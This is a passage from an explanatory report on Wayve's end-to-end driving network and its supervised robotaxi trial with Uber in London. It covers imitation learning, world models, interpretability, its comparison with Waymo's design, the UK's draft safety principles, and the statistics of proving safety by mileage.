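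Each handover also loses information. A label such as "cyclist, 12 metres" doesn't record that the cyclist has just looked over her shoulder, unless an engineer thought to include it. A single network can use such clues without anyone having listed them in advance, but its mistakes are much harder to diagnose. When a modular car brakes for no reason, engineers can check whether it detected something that wasn't there or detected everything correctly and planned badly.

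Modular systems also take a lot of work to adapt. Jürgen Dickmann, an engineer who worked on a well-known self-driving Mercedes in 2013, recalls that developers had to redo part of the engineering and the safety case for every new region or vehicle model. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes a ride near Stuttgart in one of Wayve's Fords and sees the single network as an attempt to avoid that repeated work.

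### The sensors, and what "without HD maps" means

The London cars have radar and six cameras that cover the area around them, according to New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026). Cameras can read signs and signals, while radar measures the distance and speed of objects and works in rain and fog that would block a camera's view. The published descriptions of the London cars don't mention lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure distance and map the surroundings in three dimensions. Dickmann rode in a car without lidar in December 2025.

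Wayve claims to have cut the cost of the sensors on its test Fords to between $1,000 and $2,000, while estimates for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars start at around $30,000, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the Jaguars are built to run with nobody at the wheel and the London Fords have a safety operator.

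Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Sequoia Capital that cameras can reach human level but that avoiding some accidents requires senses beyond vision. For cars that let the driver look away or have no driver, he praised a combination of surround cameras, surround radar and a front lidar. If the London Fords do lack lidar, they fall short of the equipment he recommends for driverless cars, and the cars that eventually run without an operator may carry different sensors from those now building a driving record in London.

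"Without HD maps" means that Wayve doesn't survey a city in detail before driving there. The car still needs directions to its passenger's destination, of the kind an ordinary satnav gives. The network in Wayve's early work received a route map along with the camera images. The version that Mercedes-Benz plans to put in its production cars connects to the carmaker's own map interfaces, according to Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*. In their launch announcement, Wayve and Uber claimed only that the software does not rely on "traditional" HD maps.

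A network that has trained in London for years and encountered the same gyratory thousands of times may have learned a good deal about the city. That knowledge would be spread through the network's parameters, where nobody can look it up or correct it as they could on a map.

An HD map helps most when the car can't see well, for example when snow or parked vans hide the lane markings. It causes trouble when the street has changed since the survey. London has many roadworks, so a car using an HD map there would need frequent map updates and would have to detect when the map was wrong. A car without one avoids this problem but has to work out an unfamiliar junction from what it can see as it approaches.

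### Learning by copying people

In imitation learning, the training data consists of moments from human drives. Each moment includes what the sensors recorded, where the driver was heading and what the driver did next. The network makes its own proposal for each moment, and a formula called a loss function measures how far the proposal is from what the human did. In its textbook form, the loss is

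L(θ) = (1/N) × Σ ‖f(oᵢ, gᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here θ stands for the parameters and N for the number of recorded moments. For moment i, oᵢ is the sensor data, gᵢ is the goal, aᵢ is the human's action, and f is the network's proposal. If the human moved half a metre to the right to pass a cyclist and the network proposed 0.3 metres, the difference is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average squared error. Wayve's production system is probably more elaborate but works on the same principle.

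Without the goal gᵢ, copying fails badly at junctions. Suppose half the recorded drivers turn left at a crossroads and half turn right. If left is scored as −1 and right as +1, the proposal with the lowest average squared error is 0, which sends the car straight ahead, possibly into a wall. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) identified this ambiguity as an obstacle to learned city driving and resolved it by giving the network a command along with the image. Wayve used this idea in its 2019 system, and its researchers tested learned driving over 35 kilometres of public roads.

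Copying has another weakness, which a route command doesn't fix. Competent drivers seldom get into the positions that a half-trained network does, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. If the car drifts half a metre towards a row of parked cars, the network's next decision is more likely to be wrong, and can take the car even further from the situations in the training data.

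In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, so a 20-second drive has 200 steps. In the kinds of situations human drivers get into, it has an average 0.001 chance of an error at each step. If the car stays in such situations, the expected number of errors is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, or one in every five drives. In the worst case, the first error takes the car into an unfamiliar situation and every later step is also an error. The upper bound on the expected number of errors then grows with the square of the number of steps, reaching 0.001 × 200² = 40 for this drive.

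The 40 is the worst case. Because 0.001 is an average over the drive, all of the risk could fall on the first step, giving a 0.2 chance of an error there. A car that went wrong there would be wrong for all 200 steps, and 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the same risk is spread evenly, the first error tends to come later and the expected total is about 19. In either case, the expected errors grow faster than the length of the drive. Doubling the length to 400 steps doubles the errors of the car that stays in familiar situations, to 0.4, but quadruples the worst-case bound, to 160.

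Real cars do much better than this. Most departures from human driving are tiny, roads leave some room for error, and a car that couldn't recover from its first mistake would not get beyond track testing. The calculation still shows why a low error on recorded human drives is weak evidence of good driving, because a network can match people almost perfectly on those drives and still be unable to recover from a small mistake of its own.

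### Corrections, and training beyond imitation

Developers can reduce the problem by training the network on examples of recovery. When a person takes over from the software, the recording shows what a skilled driver does from a position the network got into. Engineers retrain the network on these moments and send it out again, and it then makes different mistakes, which produce new corrections. If the retrained network always returns to normal driving within five steps, each first error can lead to at most five mistaken steps, so the expected total over 200 steps is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1. That total now grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than its square.

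Wayve used corrections from the start. Ingenia describes an early demonstration in which a system learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with occasional corrections from a safety driver. A later model, trained on less than 40 hours of data from around Cambridge, could drive around the block and respond correctly to traffic lights. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve now also searches its data for situations the network handles poorly and concentrates further training on them. Interventions on the Uber rides are an obvious source of such situations, though a dozen cars will supply far fewer than Wayve's test and partner fleets can.

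Operator interventions are imperfect training data. The operator may take over several seconds after the actual mistake, such as choosing the wrong lane, or may take over when the car would have managed. A network that copied only the operator's corrections would learn to recover from bad situations but not to avoid them. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) addresses the problem of training a driving system to act early when it learns from imperfect human takeovers.

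Some developers add reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review of the industry's move to end-to-end models, describes how the American carmaker Rivian uses it to train for safe and smooth driving instead of pure imitation. Reinforcement learning lets a network become better than the human drivers it imitates, but the training usually takes place in a simulator so that the network's mistakes don't hurt anyone.

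### GAIA and LINGO: generated scenes and spoken explanations

Wayve builds much of its simulation with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change. The newest in its GAIA series appears to be GAIA-3. Wayve designed it mainly to evaluate end-to-end driving systems, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data, EVMagz reported. Engineers can use it to create dangerous "what-if" scenes, for example by altering a recorded drive so that the car ahead brakes hard.

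In a generated scene, other vehicles can respond to the software's driving, so engineers can see what its decisions lead to. In an ordinary recording, the traffic carries on as before even if the software brakes earlier than the human did. A simulator can put the car in thousands of awkward positions that no human driver would have recorded, which helps engineers address the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell described.

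In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) converted video, text and the car's actions into small units called tokens and trained the first version of the model to predict the next token, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a sentence. *GAIA-2* (2025) introduced a model that generates matching video for several cameras at once, in British, American and German settings. Wayve's first attempt, in 2018, had about 100,000 parameters and simulated an image of 30 by 3 pixels.

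Kendall credits world models with some of the software's more careful habits, such as edging forward at a blind turn until it can see, or slowing down in fog. World models may well have helped, but the network could also have learned both habits by copying good human drivers, who do the same.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether realistic video leads to better planning or merely provides extra training data. A world model is also likely to be least accurate about the rare dangers engineers most want to test, because it learns from recorded driving, which contains few crashes or near-crashes. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that anyone with a perfect simulator would already have solved self-driving.

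LINGO, Wayve's language model for driving, came out of a project that began in 2021. It can comment on a drive and answer questions about what looks risky or what will happen next. Kendall gave three reasons for adding language: text gives the network more to learn from than images alone, passengers could one day talk to the car, and engineers or regulators could ask it why it did something. When he gave the interview, apparently in late 2025, Wayve's demonstrations ran on computers outside the car because those on board were not powerful enough. He expected the next generation of Nvidia chips to be powerful enough.

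An answer in plain English would make the software easier to question, but it might not be true. A model can learn to produce the explanation a person would give ("I slowed for the pedestrian") while something else in the image caused the car to slow. Engineers could test the explanation by removing the pedestrian from a simulation of the scene. If the car still slowed, the explanation would be wrong. Other developers are working on explanations too. Motional, an American robotaxi company, and researchers at MIT have built a system that explains a car's decisions in real time, according to *Motional and MIT AI explains self-driving car decisions* (Daws, 2026).

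### What Wayve's tests in new cities show

The most direct evidence for Wayve's claim that its software can drive in any city is the 500-city tour of 2025. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) gives more detail about the first 90 cities, which one version of the software drove in 90 days. Wayve's own test fleet had never used the software before in 62% of them (about 56 cities), though there was some data from carmakers or other fleets for most of these. For 14% of the 90 (about 13 cities), there was no earlier data.

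By then the software had driven more than 10,000 supervised hours on the tour, half of them in dense urban areas. That averages about 110 hours per city, enough to encounter a good variety of streets but not many rare dangers. Wayve again did not report the number of interventions.

Some new cities also involved kinds of driving already covered in training. The training data came from Wayve's fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, as well as from partners. A network trained on driving in Stuttgart, for example, has already been exposed to the signs and priority rules used in other German towns. Moving to a new country is a harder test, and Wayve's results in new countries involved some local training.

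When Wayve took its software to the United States, it got close to its British performance after another 500 hours of American driving data, or about three months of full-time driving for one person, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Kendall said the software came within 10% of the company's best performance and that Germany then took less data, partly because the network had already learned to drive on the right. It did have to learn not to turn right at red lights, which is often legal in the United States. In Japan, journalists rode through central Tokyo in a Nissan running Wayve's software four months after Wayve first drove there.

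These results are strong evidence that Wayve can expand quickly. They also show that local experience still matters, which partly conflicts with the idea of a driver that needs no preparation. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that measures of safety and smoothness were almost uniform across countries, while the software had more trouble with navigation, road signs and local driving cultures. This seems plausible, because pedestrians look much the same in Osaka and Leeds, while road signs differ much more. Trouble with signs can also affect safety, for example when a car misreads a no-entry sign.

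On Dickmann's ride, the car had to make a right-angle turn in an old town near Stuttgart, an unfamiliar setting for a car developed mostly in Britain. Parked vehicles had narrowed the street to little more than one lane, and a delivery van was coming the other way. The car slowed early, kept to the right and got around without clipping the kerb. Dickmann had expected hype and came away cautiously optimistic. But he had only one morning in the car and saw no heavy rain, snow or low sun, all of which degrade camera images.

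### The trouble with one large network

Carmakers like Wayve's software for its flexibility, but at least one is uneasy about its decision-making. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, called the software the "most advanced" and said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report. Nissan is a customer and an investor, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

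Engineers can record every number inside the network, but no single number means "cyclist" or "give way", and thousands of them may contribute to one decision. This makes it hard to explain a past mistake or predict the next one. Prediction is hard because engineers can't list the conditions under which the network will fail, as they might list the cases that a written rule doesn't cover. Two scenes that look alike to a person could differ in a way that changes the network's decision.

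Faults are also harder to fix in Wayve's system. In a modular system, an engineer who finds a bad rule can change it and check what else depends on it. Wayve would usually have to retrain its model, which changes many parameters at once and may make the car worse at something it used to do well. Kendall acknowledged the need to find such regressions quickly and named measurement as one of the areas with the most room for research.

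He doesn't accept that the network is a black box. He told Sequoia Capital that the criticism was probably fair five or ten years ago, but that engineers now have good tools for studying how these systems reason. He also thinks it is naive to expect that each action of a complex machine can be traced to a line of code. He is right that older systems were often less transparent than they looked in diagrams, since a car running on millions of lines of code can fail through an interaction that none of its programmers foresaw.

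Wayve's stronger argument is that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict, as Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Reuters. Human drivers, he said, stay safe by becoming more cautious when they don't know what will come next. If the network has learned that general caution, it could cope with a situation nobody wrote a rule for, but it is difficult to check that it has. An engineer can read a written rule to stop for an obstacle and know when it applies, though the rule may be crude.

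University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announced a standard method, developed with Wayve, for testing the datasets behind self-driving systems. Such tests could reveal, for instance, that a network's training data includes too few wet nights, but not what the network learned from the examples it had. Dickmann expects the hardest questions about end-to-end systems to arise when developers have to build a formal safety case for European approval.

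Siddartha Khastgir, whose department at Warwick worked on that method, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy than traditional ones, but that he would not call either technology safer. Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, sees Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several approaches that might succeed. He expects driverless systems to take at least another decade to spread safely across the United States.

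### Waymo's alternative

Waymo's current design resembles Wayve's more than their dispute might suggest. Waymo's early cars used many small specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. The company has since merged these into fewer, larger models because the old arrangement became impossible to maintain, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

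Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the newer system. One component combines data from cameras, lidar and radar for fast reactions. A slower one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can suggest turning around even if the lane beside it is clear. A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and to produce possible paths.

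Waymo trains these components together, so training can use errors in the final path to correct the earlier stages, as in an end-to-end network. But Waymo also makes the system produce readable descriptions along the way, including objects, their properties and the layout of the road. A separate onboard system then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. This checker is itself partly AI, so Waymo still relies on learning to catch mistakes.

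| | Wayve's London cars | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Six cameras and radar | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| HD map | None | One input among several |
| Main driving software | One end-to-end network | Large models trained together, with readable intermediate outputs |
| Check on the planned path | A learned "safety map"; it is unclear whether a separate check exists | A separate onboard system that can reject a path |

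Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't start over when that happens. The Axios article that carried the interview, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), also pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry suit its own strengths. If regulators demanded lidar, HD maps and a separate safety checker, newer rivals would have to spend more to reach the market.

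Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that its combination of methods works, but weaker evidence that each part is necessary, because the cars had all the parts at once. To settle that, Waymo would need to publish what happened when it removed the map or the checker, and Thirumalai gave Axios no such figures. He did say that the cars could see far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed. That is a reasonable argument for lidar, but it is of little help in deciding whether to train one network or several.

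Kendall rejects the proposal, which he has heard many times, to combine end-to-end AI with "hard constraints". He told Sequoia Capital that combining a rule-based system with a learned one can give the "worst of both worlds" or simply add cost and complexity. A rule-based checker that is too lenient will miss the errors it was meant to catch, while one that is too cautious will stop the car from doing the right thing, such as crossing a white line to get around a broken-down lorry.

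But Kendall also said in the same interview that Wayve can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and has to design the system to be safe if something fails. Reuters reported that Wayve's engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. This sounds somewhat like Waymo's readable outputs, except that Wayve's network learns to produce the map instead of following rules that programmers wrote. If the same network produces both the map and the path, one error could corrupt both. For example, a cyclist the network failed to detect would be missing from the map, and a path through her would look safe.

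It is unclear whether the London cars also have hand-written checks, such as a fixed limit on speed or braking distance. Wayve and Uber say the software does not rely on hand-coded rules, but that does not rule out a few such checks. For now the safety operator independently checks the car's path, and Wayve will need another way to do this before the cars run without an operator.

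## Whether the cars are safe enough, and how that could be shown

Nobody outside Wayve can yet tell how safe its cars would be without the operator, and the government has not finished writing the test they would have to pass. Serious crashes are so rare that fifteen cars in London can't drive enough for a crash count to show how safe they are. Waymo has driven enough for such a count and has very good results, but those results come from a different system in American cities. The case for Wayve in London will therefore have to rest largely on tests, simulation and written argument, and Wayve has published little of this.

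### The legal standard and what it leaves open

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Transport Secretary must write a statement of safety principles and use it to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

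The second aim is broad enough to give some legal basis to Wolmar's complaint that safety claims leave out the journeys robotaxis replace.

Parliament did not define "careful and competent". The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether a person drove below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to one person on one occasion, and its meaning is less clear for a fleet, whose safety is measured as a rate of crashes over millions of miles.

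The UK government published a draft of the principles for consultation on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the closing date as 9 September, which was six days after the first public rides. No final statement appears to have come out by early December. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle under the Act. Ministers planned to have the remaining regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

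The draft has ten principles, and most describe good driving. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and take care around the people most at risk in a collision. It should also drive only in the conditions its designers built it for.

The Act allows a higher standard than careful and competent, but ministers chose the minimum. They argue that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, that a planned United Nations regulation uses much the same phrase, and that stricter rules would delay any safety benefits. Some respondents to the earlier call for evidence thought this was too lenient for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replies that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes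 people who are drunk, distracted or reckless.

How much better is unclear. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. Members of the public at workshops for the DfT liked the idea of using the advanced driving test as the standard. Either would be easier to apply than the phrase "careful and competent" alone.

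Some respondents wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The UK government decided against this because British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, local crash records are sometimes unreliable, and crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will be as safe as such drivers.

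That inference is less reliable for software than for people. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, but can assume that someone who drives well in that time also knows a child may follow a ball into the road. A neural network could drive perfectly for the same hour and still fail at something no human would get wrong. The draft also has no principle on explainability, which ministers want to deal with elsewhere. Because Wayve's network is hard to inspect, assessors would have to judge it mainly by what the car does, which makes the choice of tests very important.

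### Why fifteen cars can't prove it by mileage

If the 15 cars TfL has approved each drove 150 miles every day, they would cover about 820,000 miles a year between them. Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year, and its vehicles drive roughly 330 billion miles, or about one death for every 200 million miles.

Even a rather dangerous car will usually go several million miles without killing anyone, so a short record with no deaths proves very little. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about

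P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

Showing with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse than the average requires a death-free record so long that a fleet with exactly the average death rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the record must cover the distance over which the average rate would produce three expected deaths. At one death per 200 million miles, that is 600 million miles. The London cars, at 820,000 miles a year, would need about 730 years to drive that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 950 million miles.

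The figure of 730 years is also based only on a comparison with the average driver. If careful and competent drivers kill half as many people per mile, it doubles to 1,460 years.

Injury collisions are much more common and so need far fewer miles. Police in Great Britain record around 100,000 a year, or one for every 3.3 million vehicle miles. But most collisions involve more than one vehicle, and what matters for a fleet is how often one of its own cars is involved. Waymo, which explains this trap at length on its safety data page, puts the American average at 1.8 vehicles per crash. If the British figure is similar, a vehicle is involved in an injury collision about once every 1.8 million miles. (The same correction would shorten the 730 years for deaths, but it would still leave more than 400.)

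| What is counted | Assumed rate | Miles needed with none | Time with 15 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road deaths | 1 per 200 million miles | 600 million | 730 years |
| Injury collisions, British average | 1 per 1.8 million miles | 5.4 million | 6.6 years |
| Injury collisions, if London's rate is three times the average | 1 per 0.6 million miles | 1.8 million | 2.2 years |

The last row is an illustration, but crowded cities do have more injuries per mile. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix.

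TfL has approved the trial for one year. At the average British rate of injury collisions, 15 ordinary drivers covering the same distance would have a 63% chance of getting through the year without one. At three times that rate, they would still have a 25% chance. So if Wayve's cars hurt nobody in their first year, that will be only weak evidence that the software drives better than people do. A year with two or three injury collisions would be more informative, though someone would have to check who caused them.

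A fleet of a thousand cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover the 5.4 million miles in about five weeks, although the 600 million would still take 11 years. London therefore can't get crash statistics from a driverless fleet until it has allowed a fairly large one. It could let the fleet grow in steps and check the injuries at each step, but it would have to allow the first driverless cars on the basis of other evidence.

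Software updates make safety even harder to show, because these calculations assume that the same driver covers all the miles, and Wayve updates its models month by month. Strictly, each new version would start again from zero. In practice an update probably changes the risk only a little, so the earlier miles should still count, but not in full.

### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

Waymo is the company with enough miles to do this properly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas, and had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

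To get this result, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator in which anyone was allegedly hurt, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human figure from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. It weights that figure towards the districts where its cars drive most, since a fleet that works mainly in busy centres would otherwise look worse than it is. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police.

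The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark. They had about 180 injury crashes in total, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000 over the same distance. About three of the cars' crashes killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

The allowance for unreported crashes is open to question because it uses a national estimate, which may not fit these cities. Without any allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%, and the figure for serious injuries doesn't use one. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Some of those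 rear-end crashes must have been other drivers hitting a Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own study. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only the reported crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. For all crashes, the results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers sorted the crashes themselves but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

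A separate team found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's own 82%, which makes it hard to attribute the result to the method used. Insurance data support a similar conclusion. Research that the UK government cites in its consultation found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

A harder objection is that Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk ones, which is a lower standard than the British one of a careful and competent driver. Waymo does have a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but it can't turn the model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, the rate for Waymo's cars would still be 64% lower than theirs. The benchmark is too easy, but Waymo's lead is so large that its cars would probably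 beat a stricter one too.

### What a crash count misses

Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, gave the London Assembly Transport Committee a much less favourable account. Wolmar reports that Tumlin described numerous problems, including trouble with emergency vehicles and, above all, congestion from cars so cautious that they stop in the middle of the road. Wolmar may have picked out the worst of Tumlin's account, but the committee also regarded hesitant cars as a source of both danger and delay.

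Waymo's method would miss some of this danger. It leaves out any crash in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out such vehicles too. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a van, the robotaxi isn't counted. The same rule applies to human drivers, but the comparison still favours robotaxis if they stop in awkward places more often than people do. However, Waymo's cars would have had to cause more than 800 uncounted injury crashes to cancel out its advantage. Tumlin's evidence is a good reason to collect data on stoppages and near misses, but it doesn't overturn the injury figures.

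A similar gap appeared on California's freeways in November 2026. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets.

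A crash count would treat those freeway trips as safe miles because there was no crash. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% figure was no guide to how the cars would behave there. The episode matters to London mainly because of the roadworks. A car that has driven millions of ordinary miles can still misread a police officer's car parked across the lane, or cones and barriers, which are common in London.

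A fleet's safety record may also be a poor guide to how its cars drive now. Sellers, writing for the insurance trade, reports complaints from San Francisco residents that Waymo's once deferential cars have become pushy since recent software releases (Sellers, in *Robotaxi hooligans*). If they have, the cars drove most of the 271 million miles more cautiously than they drive today. Residents' complaints are weak evidence that the cars have become more dangerous, and slightly more assertive driving might even reduce the stoppages that Tumlin objects to.

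Yarin and Anand (2026), former safety managers at the ride-hailing firm Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for the passenger without the car hitting anything. They accept that robotaxis crash less than human drivers.

### From Waymo in San Francisco to Wayve in London

Waymo's record shows that a driverless car can be much safer than the average driver in a busy city, which was a guess ten years ago. This makes Wayve's ambition more believable, but it doesn't show whether Wayve has achieved it.

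The two systems differ in ways that could matter for safety, since Waymo's cars have lidar, a detailed map and a separate check on each planned path. Companies also differ in ways outsiders can't measure. IIHS counted crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, and found 50 involving cars from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo's, and 10 involving Zoox's. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo disclosed its driverless miles. The 82% that techUK gives for "self-driving cars in other countries" is probably one company's result.

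The cities and their human drivers differ too. The 82% is relative to American drivers, who have far more fatal crashes per mile than British drivers. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is slightly higher than the British average of about 0.55 calculated above. The two rates aren't really comparable, because the British one includes motorways and country roads and leaves out unreported injuries. Even so, a car could match Waymo's performance and look less impressive beside British drivers.

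The draft safety principles would make it difficult to rely on the American figures. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's study meets neither condition. The government calls the study encouraging but notes that it covers one operator and that its results may not hold for others.

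Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* calls for more independent research and says operators must show, in each location, that their cars can mix safely with people who walk, wheel or cycle. The charity also insists that a London trial must have "no mistakes, from day one". No driver could promise that, and the government says zero collisions would be unrealistic. The demand for local proof is much more reasonable, provided it doesn't mean crash statistics that only a large driverless fleet could supply.

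### Evidence other than miles

Proof that the cars are safe enough might follow the rules in a planned United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027. It would require a developer to run a safety management system, have its test methods evaluated, and present a structured safety case. The tests would take place in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

Simulation helps most with rare events. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles. The London fleet would encounter this about eight times a year, while a simulator could run it 10,000 times in a morning, with different children, vans and weather. Engineers still have to check the simulator against the real world. If simulated cars stop in a shorter distance on a wet road than real ones do, even 10,000 successful runs provide very little evidence that the real cars are safe.

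Track tests use a real car and real brakes. Engineers can pull a dummy child into the car's path at a known moment and measure how far away the car starts to slow. At 20 mph a car covers about nine metres a second, so if it detects the dummy half a second late, it starts braking four and a half metres closer. In *Safety is our business*, Oxa, a British competitor of Wayve, says it pushes its software to its limits on a closed course, applies the lessons on public roads, and keeps monitoring the vehicles once they are in use. Track tests cover only situations that someone has thought of in advance.

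A safety case combines such results into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. One claim might be that the car won't hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. This depends on smaller claims, for instance that the cameras detect a half-hidden person early enough, that the car slows beside parked vehicles, and that it still stops if a camera fails. A reviewer can look for the weakest of these and ask for better evidence. The reviewer needs to be independent, because people who have spent years building a system are seldom the best at imagining how it will fail.

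Companies can publish a safety case without giving away their software. The transport research company TRL wrote one for an earlier set of automated vehicle trials in London and released a shorter version, *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles*. Those vehicles always had a safety driver on board, so the safety claim was easier to defend than it would be for a driverless service.

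Waymo says it has a safety case and that independent analysis is part of the process. But when a member of a mailing list for safety engineers asked whether an externally verified version was public, Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, did not know of one (Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*). He expected Waymo to need a separate case for London.

### What Wayve has published

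Wayve has published more about methods for testing self-driving software than about its own software's test results. With the University of Warwick, it ran DriveSafeAI, a government-funded project to develop safety checks for AI drivers. The partners opened a public website in 2024 to share methods with engineers and regulators, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Building confidence in AI-based AV ecosystem* (2024). Zenzic, a British body that promotes self-driving technology, describes a plan to make the checks quick to adapt to new places, using test scenarios from Wayve's own simulator. In October 2025, a Warwick professor presented the resulting framework for testing datasets to the UN body that writes vehicle regulations, according to the university.

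This work is useful, and a company that knows its system well can contribute a lot to it. But regulators should not rely on this work alone to assess Wayve. If the company helps design the method and supplies the simulator, at least some of the scenarios should come from people it doesn't employ or fund.

Wayve said at the launch that every self-driving vehicle on the Uber app must meet Uber's safety guidelines, and its website promotes a "Safety 2.0 framework". Its job advertisement for a *Robotaxi Safety Programme Lead* refers to a safety management system and a safety case, so both probably exist in some form. Wayve does not appear to have published the safety case, even in a short version like TRL's. It also has not released the number of miles its cars have driven in the Uber service, the number of collisions or the rate of interventions.

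The technology news site TNW argues that interventions, when an operator takes over from the software, matter more than fleet size, because the credibility of any application to run without operators will rest on that record. A dozen cars can produce intervention figures faster than any other statistic, but it takes care to infer from supervised miles how the cars would perform unsupervised. The total number of interventions would not help outsiders much without the miles driven on each software version and the reason for each intervention, since some interventions, such as taking over to let a passenger out at a better spot, don't prevent a crash.

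As of early December 2026, the press appears to have reported no collisions involving Wayve's London cars. The OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, also records no harm, but it dates from the licensing news in August, before the public rides began. The lack of press reports is better evidence about serious crashes than about minor ones, which might never make the news.

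At least one collision in London has involved another company's self-driving car. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo hit a motorbike on the Old Kent Road while turning right out of a queue of traffic (O'Malley, 2026, *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric*). A photograph spread online, and many people took it as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. One collision is too little evidence to show that, and a few months without a collision would also be too little to show that Wayve's cars are safe.

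## What the safety operator does, and what supervision can prove

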